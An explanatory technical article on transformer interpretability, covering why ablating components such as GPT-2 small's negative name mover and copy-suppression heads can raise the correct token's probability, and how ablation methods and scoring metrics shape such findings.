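# Model components whose removal raises the probability of the correct token in transformers

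## What does it mean when removing a component raises the correct token's probability?

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compute these probabilities by adding up the outputs of many parts. To learn what one part does, researchers often switch it off, run the model again and compare the results. Switching off a part often makes the model worse, but sometimes it makes the correct next token more probable. This means that the part was lowering the correct token's probability on that text.

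The best-known case involves indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) analyzed how GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied OpenAI model, does this task. They found that two of the components involved consistently lower the probability of "Mary".

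A component that looks harmful because removing it raises the correct token's probability can look helpful in the same model if researchers change the token they track, the prompts, what they put in place of the component, or how they score the output. The tracked token, called the target token, is usually the correct next token, though some studies track the model's own top guess.

### From components to probabilities

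In a transformer, each position in the text has its own vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vector starts as an embedding, which encodes the token at that position. Each layer then computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. It is the sum of the embedding and every output so far, and does no processing of its own. Layers pass information to each other by writing to the stream and reading from it.

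*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses "component" for anything that adds its output to this sum. In practice that mostly means an attention head, an MLP layer or a single MLP neuron. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer.

An attention head moves information between positions. Elhage and colleagues split its work into two parts that can be studied separately. The QK (query-key) circuit compares the current position with itself and every earlier one, and produces weights that sum to one and determine how much the head attends to each position. The OV (output-value) circuit determines what the head writes into the residual stream from the positions it attends to. If a head puts most of its weight on "Mary" and its OV circuit copies, the head writes a vector that makes "Mary" more likely as the next token. If the sign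 of the OV circuit were reversed, the same attention would make "Mary" less likely. Standard descriptions stack the heads of a layer together before one large matrix multiplication, but the result is identical to running each head alone and adding the outputs, so it makes sense to remove a single head.

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each token position separately. Each of its neurons responds to some pattern in the residual stream and, when active, adds its own vector to the stream.

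After the last layer the model has to turn the accumulated vector into a prediction. A normalisation step first divides the vector by a measure of its size; GPT-2 uses LayerNorm for this, and some later models use a simpler variant, RMSNorm. The unembedding matrix then converts the vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits l into probabilities p:

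p_v = exp(l_v) / Σ_u exp(l_u)

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits. Because the probabilities sum to one, a token's probability can rise while its own logit stays the same if the logits of competing tokens fall.

A transformer applies the unembedding after its last layer, but researchers often apply it to the residual stream partway through the model, or to a single component's output, to see which tokens score highest. This method, called the logit lens, gives a partial view because the vector may also carry information that later layers use but that doesn't directly affect any token's score.

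### What "removing" a component involves

Ablation replaces a component's output with something else, usually one of three substitutes. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value, because later components may rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant, and zeroing the head removes that constant too. They also found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

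Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Anything that stays constant across that set survives the ablation, so the result depends on which set is used. Every IOI sentence contains one name twice, so an average over IOI sentences would have preserved the information that a name repeats, which is part of what the model needs for the task. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences built from the same templates but with three unrelated names.

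Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, used 15 alternative prompts and found that the results of single replacements varied a lot. The method can only reveal what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a prompt about the country Angela Merkel leads and one about the country Joe Biden leads. Swapping outputs between them reveals components that distinguish the two leaders, but not a component that only encodes that the answer should be a country.

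Any of these replacements can change the output by more than one path. A component's direct effect is what its own output adds straight to the logits. To measure it, one changes that output and holds every other component at its value from the intact run. The total effect is the change in the model's output when one ablates the component and lets all later layers recompute from the altered residual stream. A logit-lens reading of a component's output gives its direct effect, at least if one keeps the normalisation factor from the intact run.

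A component's direct effect on the correct token's logit often differs from the effect of removing it because later components compensate, which researchers call self-repair. In an illustration from Rushing and Nanda, a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2 because later components make up the other 0.3. McGrath and colleagues resample-ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model on factual prompts and measured both effects on the logit of the model's top guess. The two measures disagreed in most layers. Removing a component that directly lowers the correct token's logit may therefore change that logit little, or even lower it, once the rest of the model has responded.

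### When does the target gain?

The direct effect is the part that yields to simple algebra. McGrath and colleagues show that the logits are a plain sum of layer contributions provided one freezes the scale factor in the final normalisation. Say a component adds d_v to the logit of each token v. Taking its direct effect away leaves logits l_v − d_v, and the log-probability of the target t becomes

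l_t − d_t − log Σ_v exp(l_v − d_v)

Each exp(l_v) is just p_v times the old softmax denominator. Substituting that in and subtracting the old log-probability gives the change:

change in log p_t = −d_t − log( Σ_v p_v exp(−d_v) )

For small d this is approximately

change in log p_t ≈ Σ_v p_v d_v − d_t

Removing a component raises the correct token's probability when the component contributed less to that token's logit than it did to the average token's, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. The component may still have raised the correct token's logit, because raising it a little and a strong competitor's a lot also lowers the correct token's probability.

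In a simple example, the vocabulary consists of the target token, a rival token (a wrong token that competes with the target) and a third token. The intact model gives them logits of 3, 2 and 0 respectively, so the target's probability is 0.71. The table shows the effect of removing each of three different heads.

| What the head had added to target, rival, third token | Logits after removal | Target's probability | Change in log-probability | Small-push estimate |
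|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 0, 0 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | +0.21 | +0.29 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 3, 1, 0 | 0.84 | +0.18 | +0.26 |
| 0.5, 1.5, 0 | 2.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.82 | +0.15 | +0.24 |

These heads do quite different things, but it is hard to tell them apart from the final probability alone. Removing the head in the last row lowers the target's own logit from 3 to 2.5, so someone who looked only at that logit would conclude that the head supports the right answer. But the rival's logit falls further, from 2 to 0.5, so the target's lead grows and its probability rises.

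The estimate is too high in every row. Because the exponential function curves upward, the approximation can never understate the change. The target can therefore gain only if the head pushed it less than average, but when the pushes are large, this doesn't guarantee a gain. Suppose a head had added 0, 1 and −4 to the same three tokens. The weighted average push is about +0.12, above the target's zero, so the estimate predicts a small gain. But the third token has little weight in that average only because the head was suppressing it. Removing the head raises that token's logit from 0 to 4, and the target's probability falls from 0.71 to 0.26.

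The small-push estimate also equals (1 − p_t) times the average push on the other tokens minus the push on the target, with the subtraction done first. When the model is already nearly certain of the target, 1 − p_t is close to zero, so removing even a component that lowers the target's probability can add little to its log-probability.

All of this assumed a frozen normalisation factor, and in a real ablation it moves. Rushing and Nanda derive the correction for a head with nothing after it except the final normalisation. If S is the scale the model divided by before the ablation and S′ the scale afterwards,

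change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream, so the normalization scale falls from S to S′ and every remaining logit grows. Suppose the target's logit is 15 above the vocabulary average, the head adds 0.2 to it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Zero-ablating the head subtracts 0.20 from the target's logit and the rescaling adds about 0.30, so the logit rises by about 0.10 even though the head had been supporting it. Rushing and Nanda observed increases of this kind when they zero-ablated a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, a small research model. Scaling up all the logits also sharpens the distribution, which favours the most likely token. If that token is the target, its probability can rise after an ablation even though the component was not opposing it.

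### Scores that disagree

The most common alternative to scoring the output by probability is the logit difference, which is the correct token's logit minus that of a chosen rival. In IOI, this is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Even an intact model can have a large logit difference while giving the correct token only moderate probability. Over 100,000 IOI examples, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, which corresponds to odds of roughly 35 to 1 in favour of the correct name. The model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time but gave it an average probability of only 49%. Much of the remaining probability must have gone to tokens that are neither name.

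Logit difference and probability can disagree about whether a head is harmful, because probability also depends on tokens other than the target and its rival. Suppose the logits are 2 for the target, 1.5 for the rival and 2 for a third token, and we remove a head that had added 1, 1.2 and 0 to them. The new logits are 1, 0.3 and 2. The logit difference rises from 0.5 to 0.7, which suggests the head was harmful, but the target's probability falls from 0.38 to 0.24, which suggests it was useful. In the IOI task, such a head might mostly raise the logits of names in general, and the wrong name's slightly more. Removing a head that only promotes the third token raises the target's probability but doesn't change the logit difference.

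When scores conflict, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, because it cancels out contributions that raise both names equally, and because components add to logits and don't multiply probabilities. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the logit's starting value. They also warn that the logit difference can grow because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell. If the model strongly favoured the wrong answer to begin with, they add, any ablation that damages the model and flattens its output will look like an improvement. They advise checking the logits of both answers separately. Raw probability can miss components that hurt performance, as Zhang and Nanda (2023) report in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

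Whether removing a component raises the correct token's probability depends on the softmax condition above, and a rise in logit difference doesn't establish that this condition holds. Much of the published evidence still uses logit difference, which is reasonable for the narrower question of whether a component favours one name over another.

### Three routes to a gain

The simplest way for a component to reduce the correct token's probability is to directly lower that token's logit. The two heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small do this on IOI by attending to "Mary" and lowering its logit. A component that directly lowers a particular token's logit is a suppressing component.

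A component may instead lower the correct token's probability by promoting a rival token, without suppressing the correct one. This can be a side effect of useful behavior, as Elhage and colleagues describe in one-layer models they trained without MLP layers. A single head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its QK and OV circuits handle the pieces separately and can't represent every three-way combination. After "keep … in", where "mind" is correct, the head therefore also promotes "bay" somewhat. They consider this a bug, though probably a good tradeoff for the model overall.

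A component can also act through others, with little direct effect of its own on either answer. In IOI, what Wang and colleagues call S-Inhibition heads steer the attention of the heads that copy names to the output away from "John", which leaves "Mary" as the name to copy. A head that steered them away from "Mary" would lower the probability of "Mary" while writing nothing against it. So would a component that supplied the signal a suppressing head depends on. In these cases, the logit lens would show next to nothing when applied to the component's own output. The change still has to reach the output through some component's direct effect, as McGrath and colleagues point out, so one can look for that component.

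Ablation alone does not show which route produced the gain. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a higher log-probability for the target is equally consistent with a boost to the target and a cut to its competitors. Measuring the component's direct effect on each token separately distinguishes suppression of the target from promotion of its rivals. To trace influence through later components, researchers use path patching, which replaces a component's output only along chosen connections. Patching just the connection from a head to the logits isolates the direct effect, while patching the connection from that head to a later one shows whether the later head depends on it. Ablating component A alone does not distinguish a case where A influences the output only through B from one where A acts on the output directly and B reads A and amplifies or cancels its contribution.

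A single component can combine routes, of course, and which one dominates may vary from prompt to prompt.

### "Negative" on which task?

A negative component is one whose ablation raises the target token's score on a given set of prompts, so a component can be negative on one set and not on another. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component that always subtracts 1 from the logit of any name that has already appeared twice. On IOI that name is "John", the wrong answer, so the component helps. On prompts where the repeated name is the right answer, the component is negative, although it still suppresses the repeated name in the same way.

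One of the two heads that oppose "Mary" in GPT-2 small lowers the model's overall loss, the average penalty for giving low probability to the token that actually comes next. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found this on a large sample of web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict a second "love". The head pushes "love" down, which can raise the probability of "war". On IOI, the token it pushes down happens to be the correct one.

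The three-token example shows how a useful component can look purely harmful. Suppose the intact model's probabilities are exactly right, so the first token follows in 71% of texts that begin this way. Removing the head that subtracted 1 from that token's logit raises the log-probability of the token that follows by 0.21 in those 71% of cases and lowers it by 0.79 in the other 29%. On average it drops by about 0.09, so the model is worse off without the head. A researcher who tested only prompts on which the first token is correct would see only gains. Test sets for narrow tasks usually look like that, since each prompt comes with an answer the model is supposed to prefer.

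Negative components make it harder to identify a circuit, a subset of components and connections that supposedly carries out a task. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a proposed circuit might include only half the components that help, leave out all those that hurt, and still match or beat the full model's score. They call this an unsolved problem. A high score is therefore not enough to show that a circuit is complete.

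Removing heads can still produce real gains on a task. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) searched three models of about 3 billion parameters for sets of up to three heads whose zero ablation raises accuracy on a task. They found such sets for arithmetic, coding and two language benchmarks, and confirmed the gains on examples they had not used in the search. Accuracy is a coarser measure than the probability of a single next token, and they caution that the gains do not show what the removed heads compute.

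They also built a small theoretical model in which a head harms one task even though training has worked perfectly. Two equally frequent tasks share an input U, which is +1 or −1 at random. The correct output does not depend on U on task A but includes a times U on task B. If the model must give U the same coefficient on both tasks, the best compromise is a/2, which gives a squared error of a²/4 on each. Nguyen and colleagues prove that gradient descent from a small random start concentrates the conflicting feature in particular heads. Removing the part that carries U lowers the error on task A to zero but raises it to a² on task B, which doubles the average error.

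## How do the best-studied suppressing heads in GPT-2 small work?

The two heads that lower the logit of "Mary" in GPT-2 small are L10H7 and L11H10. The labels give the layer and then the head, counting from zero, so the heads are in the last two of the model's 12 layers. Wang and colleagues found them while tracing how the model completes IOI sentences, and speculated that they help it avoid high loss when its prediction is wrong. McDougall and colleagues later found that, on ordinary web text, L10H7 lowers the logits of tokens that the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text.

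### Finding the heads

Wang and colleagues started from the logits and worked backwards. They path-patched each head's connection to the logits at the final position (the word "to"), substituting the head's output from sentences with three unrelated names. If the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" then fell, the head had been raising it, and if the difference rose, the head had been lowering it. The experiment let later MLP layers recompute, so it includes some influence that a strict measure of direct effect would exclude.

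Only a few heads, all in the last three layers, had a large effect. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 sharply lowered the logit difference, and patching L10H7 or L11H10 sharply raised it. The intact model still prefers the correct name almost every time, so L10H7 and L11H10 reduce the logit difference but rarely by enough to make the model prefer the wrong name.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the three helpful heads copy names in general. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, passed it through each head's OV circuit as if the head attended only to that position, and converted the result to logits. A head's copy score is the share of 1,000 such samples in which the name's logit was among the five highest. All three heads scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head, so the researchers called them name mover heads.

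Wang and colleagues flipped the sign of the OV circuit in L10H7 and L11H10 and ran the same test. The two heads had a negative copy score of 98%, against 12% for an average head, so the researchers call them negative name mover heads. They attend to names much as the name movers do, but write in the opposite direction, so the more they attend to "Mary", the more they lower the logit of "Mary". This rules out the possibility that patching them raises the logit difference only because they had been promoting "John".

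Wang and colleagues also mean-ablated every attention head outside the 26 they considered part of the IOI circuit, which left a logit difference of 3.10. They then ablated the negative heads.

| Negative heads removed from the circuit | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 3.10 |
| L11H10 | 3.13 |
| L10H7 | 3.27 |
| Both | 4.07 |

Removing both L10H7 and L11H10 raises the odds of "Mary" over "John" from about 22:1 to about 59:1, if the mean logit differences are converted directly to odds. Removing either head alone has very little effect. L11H10 lowers the logit difference by 0.80 when L10H7 is missing, but by only 0.03 when L10H7 is present. A researcher who ablated only one head at a time in this circuit could easily conclude that neither mattered much.

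The overlap fits what McDougall and colleagues found on web text. When L10H7 suppresses a predicted token, it weakens the prediction that would activate L11H10. Removing L10H7 therefore makes L11H10 suppress the token more strongly, which is a small case of self-repair. The researchers estimate that up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on the model's loss runs through L11H10.

### S-Inhibition heads do something different

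The IOI circuit also contains four S-Inhibition heads (S for the subject, "John"), whose name makes them easy to confuse with the negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10. The S-Inhibition heads reduce attention to a token, whereas the negative name movers lower a token's logit.

From the final position, the S-Inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. They steer the name movers away from "John" by writing a signal that changes the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends. Patching the four S-Inhibition heads shifts the name movers' attention back towards the first "John".

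The signal has two parts, one for which token is the repeated name and one for where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated them by replacing the S-Inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.77 when only the token part indicated the wrong name, to −0.99 when only the position part did, and to −3.16 when both did. In the last case, the logit for "John" exceeded the logit for "Mary" by almost as much as it had originally trailed it. The name movers still copied whatever they attended to, but they now attended to "John".

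The S-Inhibition heads are among the most useful components in the circuit for predicting the target "Mary". Removing all four from the stripped-down model leaves a logit difference of only 0.24.

### Copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues describe L10H7's behaviour in three steps. In the text "All's fair in love and", components in earlier layers first predict that "love" will come next. L10H7 then attends from "and" back to the earlier "love" and writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

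The head suppresses a token only when earlier layers predict it and it already appears in the text. If the predicted token hasn't appeared, the head has no position to attend to, and it gives little attention to tokens that have appeared but aren't predicted to come next.

Similar cases occur in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", a model might predict another "Adobe", but the next word is "passwords". In a text about a tourist area in Beijing, it might predict a second "Beijing" after "A university in", where the author wrote "Northeastern". Suppressing the repeated word lowers the loss in both cases.

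To see how typical these examples are, McDougall and colleagues mean-ablated L10H7 on OpenWebText and looked at the 5% of next-token predictions where the head mattered most. These account for half of the head's total benefit to the model. They sampled from this group and counted a case as copy suppression if it met all of the following conditions:

- A token from the context was among the model's ten most confident predictions just before L10H7, according to the logit lens.
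- That token was one of the two that L10H7 attended to most.
- It was also among the ten tokens whose logits L10H7 lowered most.

Eighty percent of the sampled cases qualified, but the sample covers only predictions where the head is most useful. To learn what the head does the rest of the time, the researchers examined its weights, which are the same on every prompt, and then ran an ablation on OpenWebText as a whole.

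### What the weights show

If L10H7 suppresses copies, the weights of its OV circuit should lower the logit of whatever token the head attends to, and those of its QK circuit should direct attention to whatever token the model is currently predicting.

Testing the first prediction requires a way to represent a single token as the head would receive it. The obvious choice is the token's embedding, but GPT-2 small uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, and earlier work had found that later components often depend more on the output of the first MLP layer. McDougall and colleagues even found that deleting the original embedding from the residual stream after that layer slightly improved the model, from a loss of 3.047 to 3.044. They therefore represent a token by MLP₀(W_E), the first MLP layer's output when it processes that token's embedding alone, and call this its effective embedding.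 The test matrix for the OV circuit is then

W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E)

where W_OV is the head's OV matrix and W_U is the unembedding. Each column holds the amounts that the head would add to all the logits if it attended only to one particular token. The diagonal entry in that column is the amount it would add to the logit of that same token.

The diagonal entry is among the ten most negative in its column for 84.70% of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and in the lowest 5% for 98.86%. This idealized setup could miss what happens in real text, where the residual stream at a position carries much more than the identity of one token. So the researchers also collected pairs of positions in OpenWebText where L10H7 gave the earlier one at least 10% of its attention. In 78.24% of these pairs, the token at the earlier position was among the ten that the head suppressed most, close to the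 84.70% found from the weights.

The test of the QK circuit used the unembedding vector of a token as the query, to imitate a residual stream in which the model is predicting that token. The keys were the effective embeddings of all tokens. If the head attends to earlier occurrences of the predicted token, each token's query should match its own key best. This held for 95.72% of the vocabulary.

L10H7 seems to respond to the token that the model is predicting, and only incidentally to the current token. Because embedding and unembedding share a matrix, a head that just attends to copies of the current token might pass the same test. McDougall and colleagues checked this by using effective embeddings for the queries as well as the keys, which imitates such a head, and found a much weaker match for L10H7. In contrast, L3H0, which does attend to earlier copies of the current token, matches better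 with effective embeddings as queries.

### How much of the head is copy suppression?

A head can have a clean pattern in its weights and still do other things on most prompts. To estimate how much of L10H7's behaviour copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else from the head and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They call this a copy suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA).

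An attention head's output is a sum of vectors, one from each position it attends to, weighted by the attention. CSPA restricts this sum in two steps. It first keeps only the vectors from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicts most strongly at the current position, according to the logit lens, and replaces the others with their averages. It then reduces each remaining vector to its component along the unembedding of its source token, and keeps that component only if it is negative. In the "love" example, this preserves the part of the head's output that pushes "love" down because the head attends to "love". Effects on other tokens survive only to the extent that their unembeddings overlap with that of "love".

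The score is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If π is the intact model's distribution over next tokens and π′ the distribution after an ablation, then

D(π‖π′) = Σ_v π_v log(π_v / π′_v)

This is zero if the ablation changes nothing. There is no target token in the formula, so any change in the predictions counts, whether it makes them better or worse. McDougall and colleagues average it over OpenWebText, once for CSPA and once for an ordinary mean ablation of the head's direct effect, and define

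effect explained = 1 − D_CSPA / D_mean

For example, if mean ablation moved the distribution by an average of 0.100 and CSPA moved it by 0.023, the effect explained would be 77%. The actual figure for L10H7 was 76.9%, and it was 88.1% in the 1% of cases where mean ablation changes the predictions most.

Restricting only the positions L10H7 attends to preserves 95.2% of its effect, so nearly everything the head does comes from attending to tokens that the model is already predicting fairly strongly. Restricting only what the head writes preserves 81.1%, so most of the unexplained part must lie in the head's output rather than in its choice of positions.

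L10H7's score of 76.9% was higher than that of any other head in the last three layers. But when McDougall and colleagues applied these ablations to the other heads, they preserved more than half of the effect for many of them too, including heads that nobody considers suppressing. Part of the score apparently reflects how easy it is to score well on this test. The ranking of heads and the evidence from the weights seem like better reasons to accept the account than the percentage by itself.

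### Scoring the same ablation by loss

The result also depends on the metric. KL divergence gives little weight to tokens to which the intact model assigns very low probability. If the correct token has a probability of 0.0002 and an ablation halves it, the loss rises by 0.69, but that token adds only about 0.0001 to the KL divergence. L10H7 sometimes has effects of this kind, and CSPA tends to delete them because it keeps only positions whose tokens the model already predicts.

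McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with the model's loss on the token that actually came next. CSPA recovers 82% of the head's effect if one averages the changes in loss with their signs, so that increases and decreases cancel, but only 45% if one averages their absolute sizes.

Copy suppression accounts for most of the head's net benefit to the model (the 82% figure), but it predicts much less accurately how removing the head changes the loss on any one token (the 45% figure). In the 1% of predictions with the most extreme changes in loss, the absolute measure rises from 45% to 73.3%.

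In ordinary text, L10H7 harms the prediction on nearly half of tokens, but it is still useful because it helps more than it harms on average. This is not peculiar to suppressing heads, since most heads in the last three layers have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of predictions. Finding one prompt where ablating a head improves the prediction is therefore weak evidence that the head is unusual.

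### What copy suppression leaves out

L10H7 suppresses some tokens very little when it attends to them. The least suppressed are mostly function words such as "of", "that", "their", "for" and "the", and many of the other exceptions are connectives. Sentences often repeat "the", so an earlier "the" gives little reason to expect or avoid another one at a given position.

The head also suppresses tokens closely related to the one it attends to. In 42% of the pairs of positions from OpenWebText, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a close relative of the attended token. For example, attending to "prisons" can suppress "prison" most, and attending to "Wrap" can suppress "wrapping". The relatives include tokens that differ in capitalization or a leading space, and fragments of the same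 word, such as "keley" and "Berkeley".

Related words have similar vectors, so suppressing one inevitably suppresses others somewhat, but the average cosine similarity in these cases was only 0.52 (identical directions would give 1). McDougall and colleagues suspect that the head really suppresses a family of related tokens. This would also help explain why CSPA loses more on the output side, since it reduces each vector to the direction of a single token.

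The bigger gap is in explaining how L10H7 finds the token to attend to. CSPA uses the head's real attention pattern and discards some positions, so it doesn't test where that pattern comes from. The QK analysis suggests that the query contains the unembedding direction of the predicted token, and that this direction matches the key of an earlier copy. McDougall and colleagues tested this by recomputing the head's attention to each token using only the part of the residual stream that lies along that token's unembedding, without otherwise changing the head's output. This recovered only 25% of the KL divergence.

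They then improved the test by adding the unembedding directions of related words and fitting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary, which they evaluated on text not used for the fitting. The recovery rose to 61%, still well short of the 95.2% that the head retains when it keeps its real attention and loses only the weakly predicted positions. Much of the signal that directs L10H7's attention is evidently something other than the prediction obtained with the logit lens.

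It is unclear what this something is. Two findings suggest that it isn't part of a second, unrelated job of the head, though that remains possible in principle. First, when projecting the query onto the unembedding direction changes the attention to a token a lot, projecting it onto the remaining directions tends to do so too, so the two signals seem to work together. Second, the improved test missed badly on 57 of 6,000 predictions, and in 39 of those the head attended most to a capitalized word. To the researchers, these cases look like copy suppression that the test failed to detect. They also say that they can't predict exactly when the head will suppress a token or how strongly.

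Effective embeddings approximate the keys imperfectly too. On predictions where L10H7 was most useful, replacing the keys of the two tokens it attended to most with those tokens' effective embeddings reduced the median attention by 0.09, from an average of 0.21. Approximating the keys by running each token through the earlier layers with almost no access to its context worked somewhat better, with a median drop of 0.06.

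There is strong evidence that L10H7 attends to tokens the model is predicting, and strong evidence for what it then does to them. How it picks them out is only partly understood.

### Why the head opposes the right answer in IOI

Copy suppression explains L10H7's behaviour on IOI without assuming that the head helps work out who gave a drink to whom. By the last "to", the name movers in layer 9 have already raised the logit of "Mary", which also appears earlier in the sentence. Those are the conditions for copy suppression, so L10H7 lowers the logit of "Mary", as it does with "love".

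If this is right, the head should lose its preference for "Mary" when the name movers stop predicting it. McDougall and colleagues replaced the input that the negative heads receive from the name movers with input from sentences about three unrelated names. The average gap in attention between "Mary" and the first "John" shrank to 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10, so neither head still distinguished much between the right and the wrong name.

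In the reverse experiment, adding increasing amounts of a name mover's output to the negative heads' queries steadily increased their attention to "Mary". Adding only the part of the output that lies along the unembedding of "Mary" also steadily increased this attention. This is good causal evidence that the prediction itself attracts the attention, though the rest of the name movers' output mattered slightly more.

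L10H7 looks purely harmful on IOI because the correct answer to every prompt is a name copied from the context. It would look purely helpful on a test set of phrases where repeating an earlier word is always wrong. The label "negative name mover" accurately describes the head's effect on IOI, but it does not imply that the head specializes in names or in opposing correct answers.

McDougall and colleagues see this as a warning about studying components on a single task, and the problem isn't limited to suppressing heads. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) rechecked a head in Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had labelled a "previous-token head" based on IOI. The head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of 150 examples of more general text.

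### Anti-induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) came across heads that oppose copying before copy suppression had a name. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, they studied induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text contains A followed by B and later contains A again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and raises the logit of B as the next token. The standard test repeats a sequence of random tokens, so that a head can't rely on grammar or common phrases. It scores separately whether the head attends to the right position and whether it raises the logit of the token there.

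In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that passed the first part of the test but scored negatively on the second. These heads attended to B and then made B less likely. The researchers called these heads "anti-copying prefix-search" heads and listed them among the study's unexplained curiosities. McDougall and colleagues call them anti-induction heads.

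Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on a sequence of 100 random tokens followed by the same sequence again. The negative name mover heads suppressed the correct next token, while most of the name mover heads promoted it. Random tokens contain no indirect objects, so this suppression could not be specific to indirect object identification (IOI).

Copy suppression could explain this result. At the second A, induction heads predict B, and L10H7 responds by attending to the earlier B and lowering its logit. That B directly follows the first A, so L10H7 passes the attention part of the induction test even though it may never compare the two As itself, because an upstream induction head has already matched them. The correct token in this test is always the repeated one, so suppressing it makes L10H7 look as harmful as it does on IOI.

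McDougall and colleagues scored each head in several model families on how much it directly lowered the logit of the correct name on IOI, and on how much it directly lowered the logit of the repeated token in random sequences. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores were strongly correlated. L10H7 had the highest score in GPT-2 small on both.

The correlation supports a shared mechanism but doesn't prove that every anti-induction head is a copy suppressor. It holds only among heads that oppose the answer on both tasks, and it is based on direct effects, without the analysis of weights and attention that supports the case for L10H7. On web text, the researchers also found heads that did anti-induction or copy suppression but not both. They didn't examine the models in which Olsson and colleagues first noticed anti-induction, so the explanation for those heads is inferred from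 similar heads in other models.

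## When does a component promote a wrong answer rather than suppress the right one?

On IOI, L10H7 is a negative component because it lowers the logit of the right name. Other heads are negative because they raise the logit of a wrong answer, and they may not change the right answer's logit. Researchers have mostly found these heads with prompts that supply a wrong answer for the model to copy. Some of these prompts contain worked examples with wrong labels, and others contain a statement that contradicts a fact the model learned in training.

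Ablation alone can't distinguish a head that promotes the wrong answer from one that suppresses the right one, so experimenters need further checks. In the prompt "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", for example, the target is "Apple" and the rival is "Google".

### Telling promotion from suppression

The most direct check is to measure the head's direct effect on the right and wrong tokens separately. Many studies report only the difference between the two, which doesn't show whether the head raised the wrong token ("Google") or lowered the right one ("Apple").

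The head's attention pattern also helps identify what it does. A head has to attend to "Google" in the prompt to copy it, but a head that always raises "Google" after "developed by" doesn't need to. Attention alone doesn't show whether a head promotes or suppresses a word, because a copy-suppressing head also attends to the word but lowers its logit.

An experimenter can then replace "Google" with another wrong answer, such as "Nokia". A copying head should now promote "Nokia" instead of "Google". Last, the experimenter can make the statement true by replacing "Google" with "Apple". A copying head now promotes the target, so removing it should make the target less probable. The table shows the expected results for five idealized heads.

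| What the head does | Direct effect with "Google" in the prompt | Direct effect with "Apple" in its place | Probability of "Apple" after removal, first prompt | Probability of "Apple" after removal, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the stated answer | Raises "Google" | Raises "Apple" | Rises | Falls |
| Always favours "Google" | Raises "Google" | Raises "Google" | Rises | Rises |
| Suppresses any copied answer | Lowers "Google" | Lowers "Apple" | Falls | Rises |
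| Suppresses only false answers | Lowers "Google" | None | Falls | No change |
| Recalls the fact from "iPhone" | Raises "Apple" | Raises "Apple" | Falls | Falls |

Removing any of the bottom three heads makes "Apple" less probable on the first prompt, so we can't tell the heads apart by ablating them on that prompt alone. Much of the disagreement about heads that favour facts comes from this ambiguity. We can tell the heads apart with the second prompt because it contains a true statement.

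Real heads are less clear-cut than the table. "Google" and "Apple" are both company names with related vectors, so a head that strongly raises one will probably raise the other a little.

### Wrong labels in worked examples

Language models can often pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, called demonstrations. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied what happens when the demonstrations are wrong. They used 14 text classification datasets and 11 models, including the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. In their main setting, they shifted the labels so that every input of one class carried the same wrong label. A prompt might list "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" with the label "sport" and end with "beet" for the model to classify.

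For a task with two labels, calibrated accuracy is how often the correct label's probability exceeds its own median over the dataset, which corrects for a model's standing bias towards one label. By this measure, GPT-J averaged 65.5% with correct demonstrations and 37.4% with shifted labels. The model was copying the error in the demonstrations, not just becoming less accurate. On tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the wrong label that the demonstrations taught, about twice as often after 40 demonstrations as at the start.

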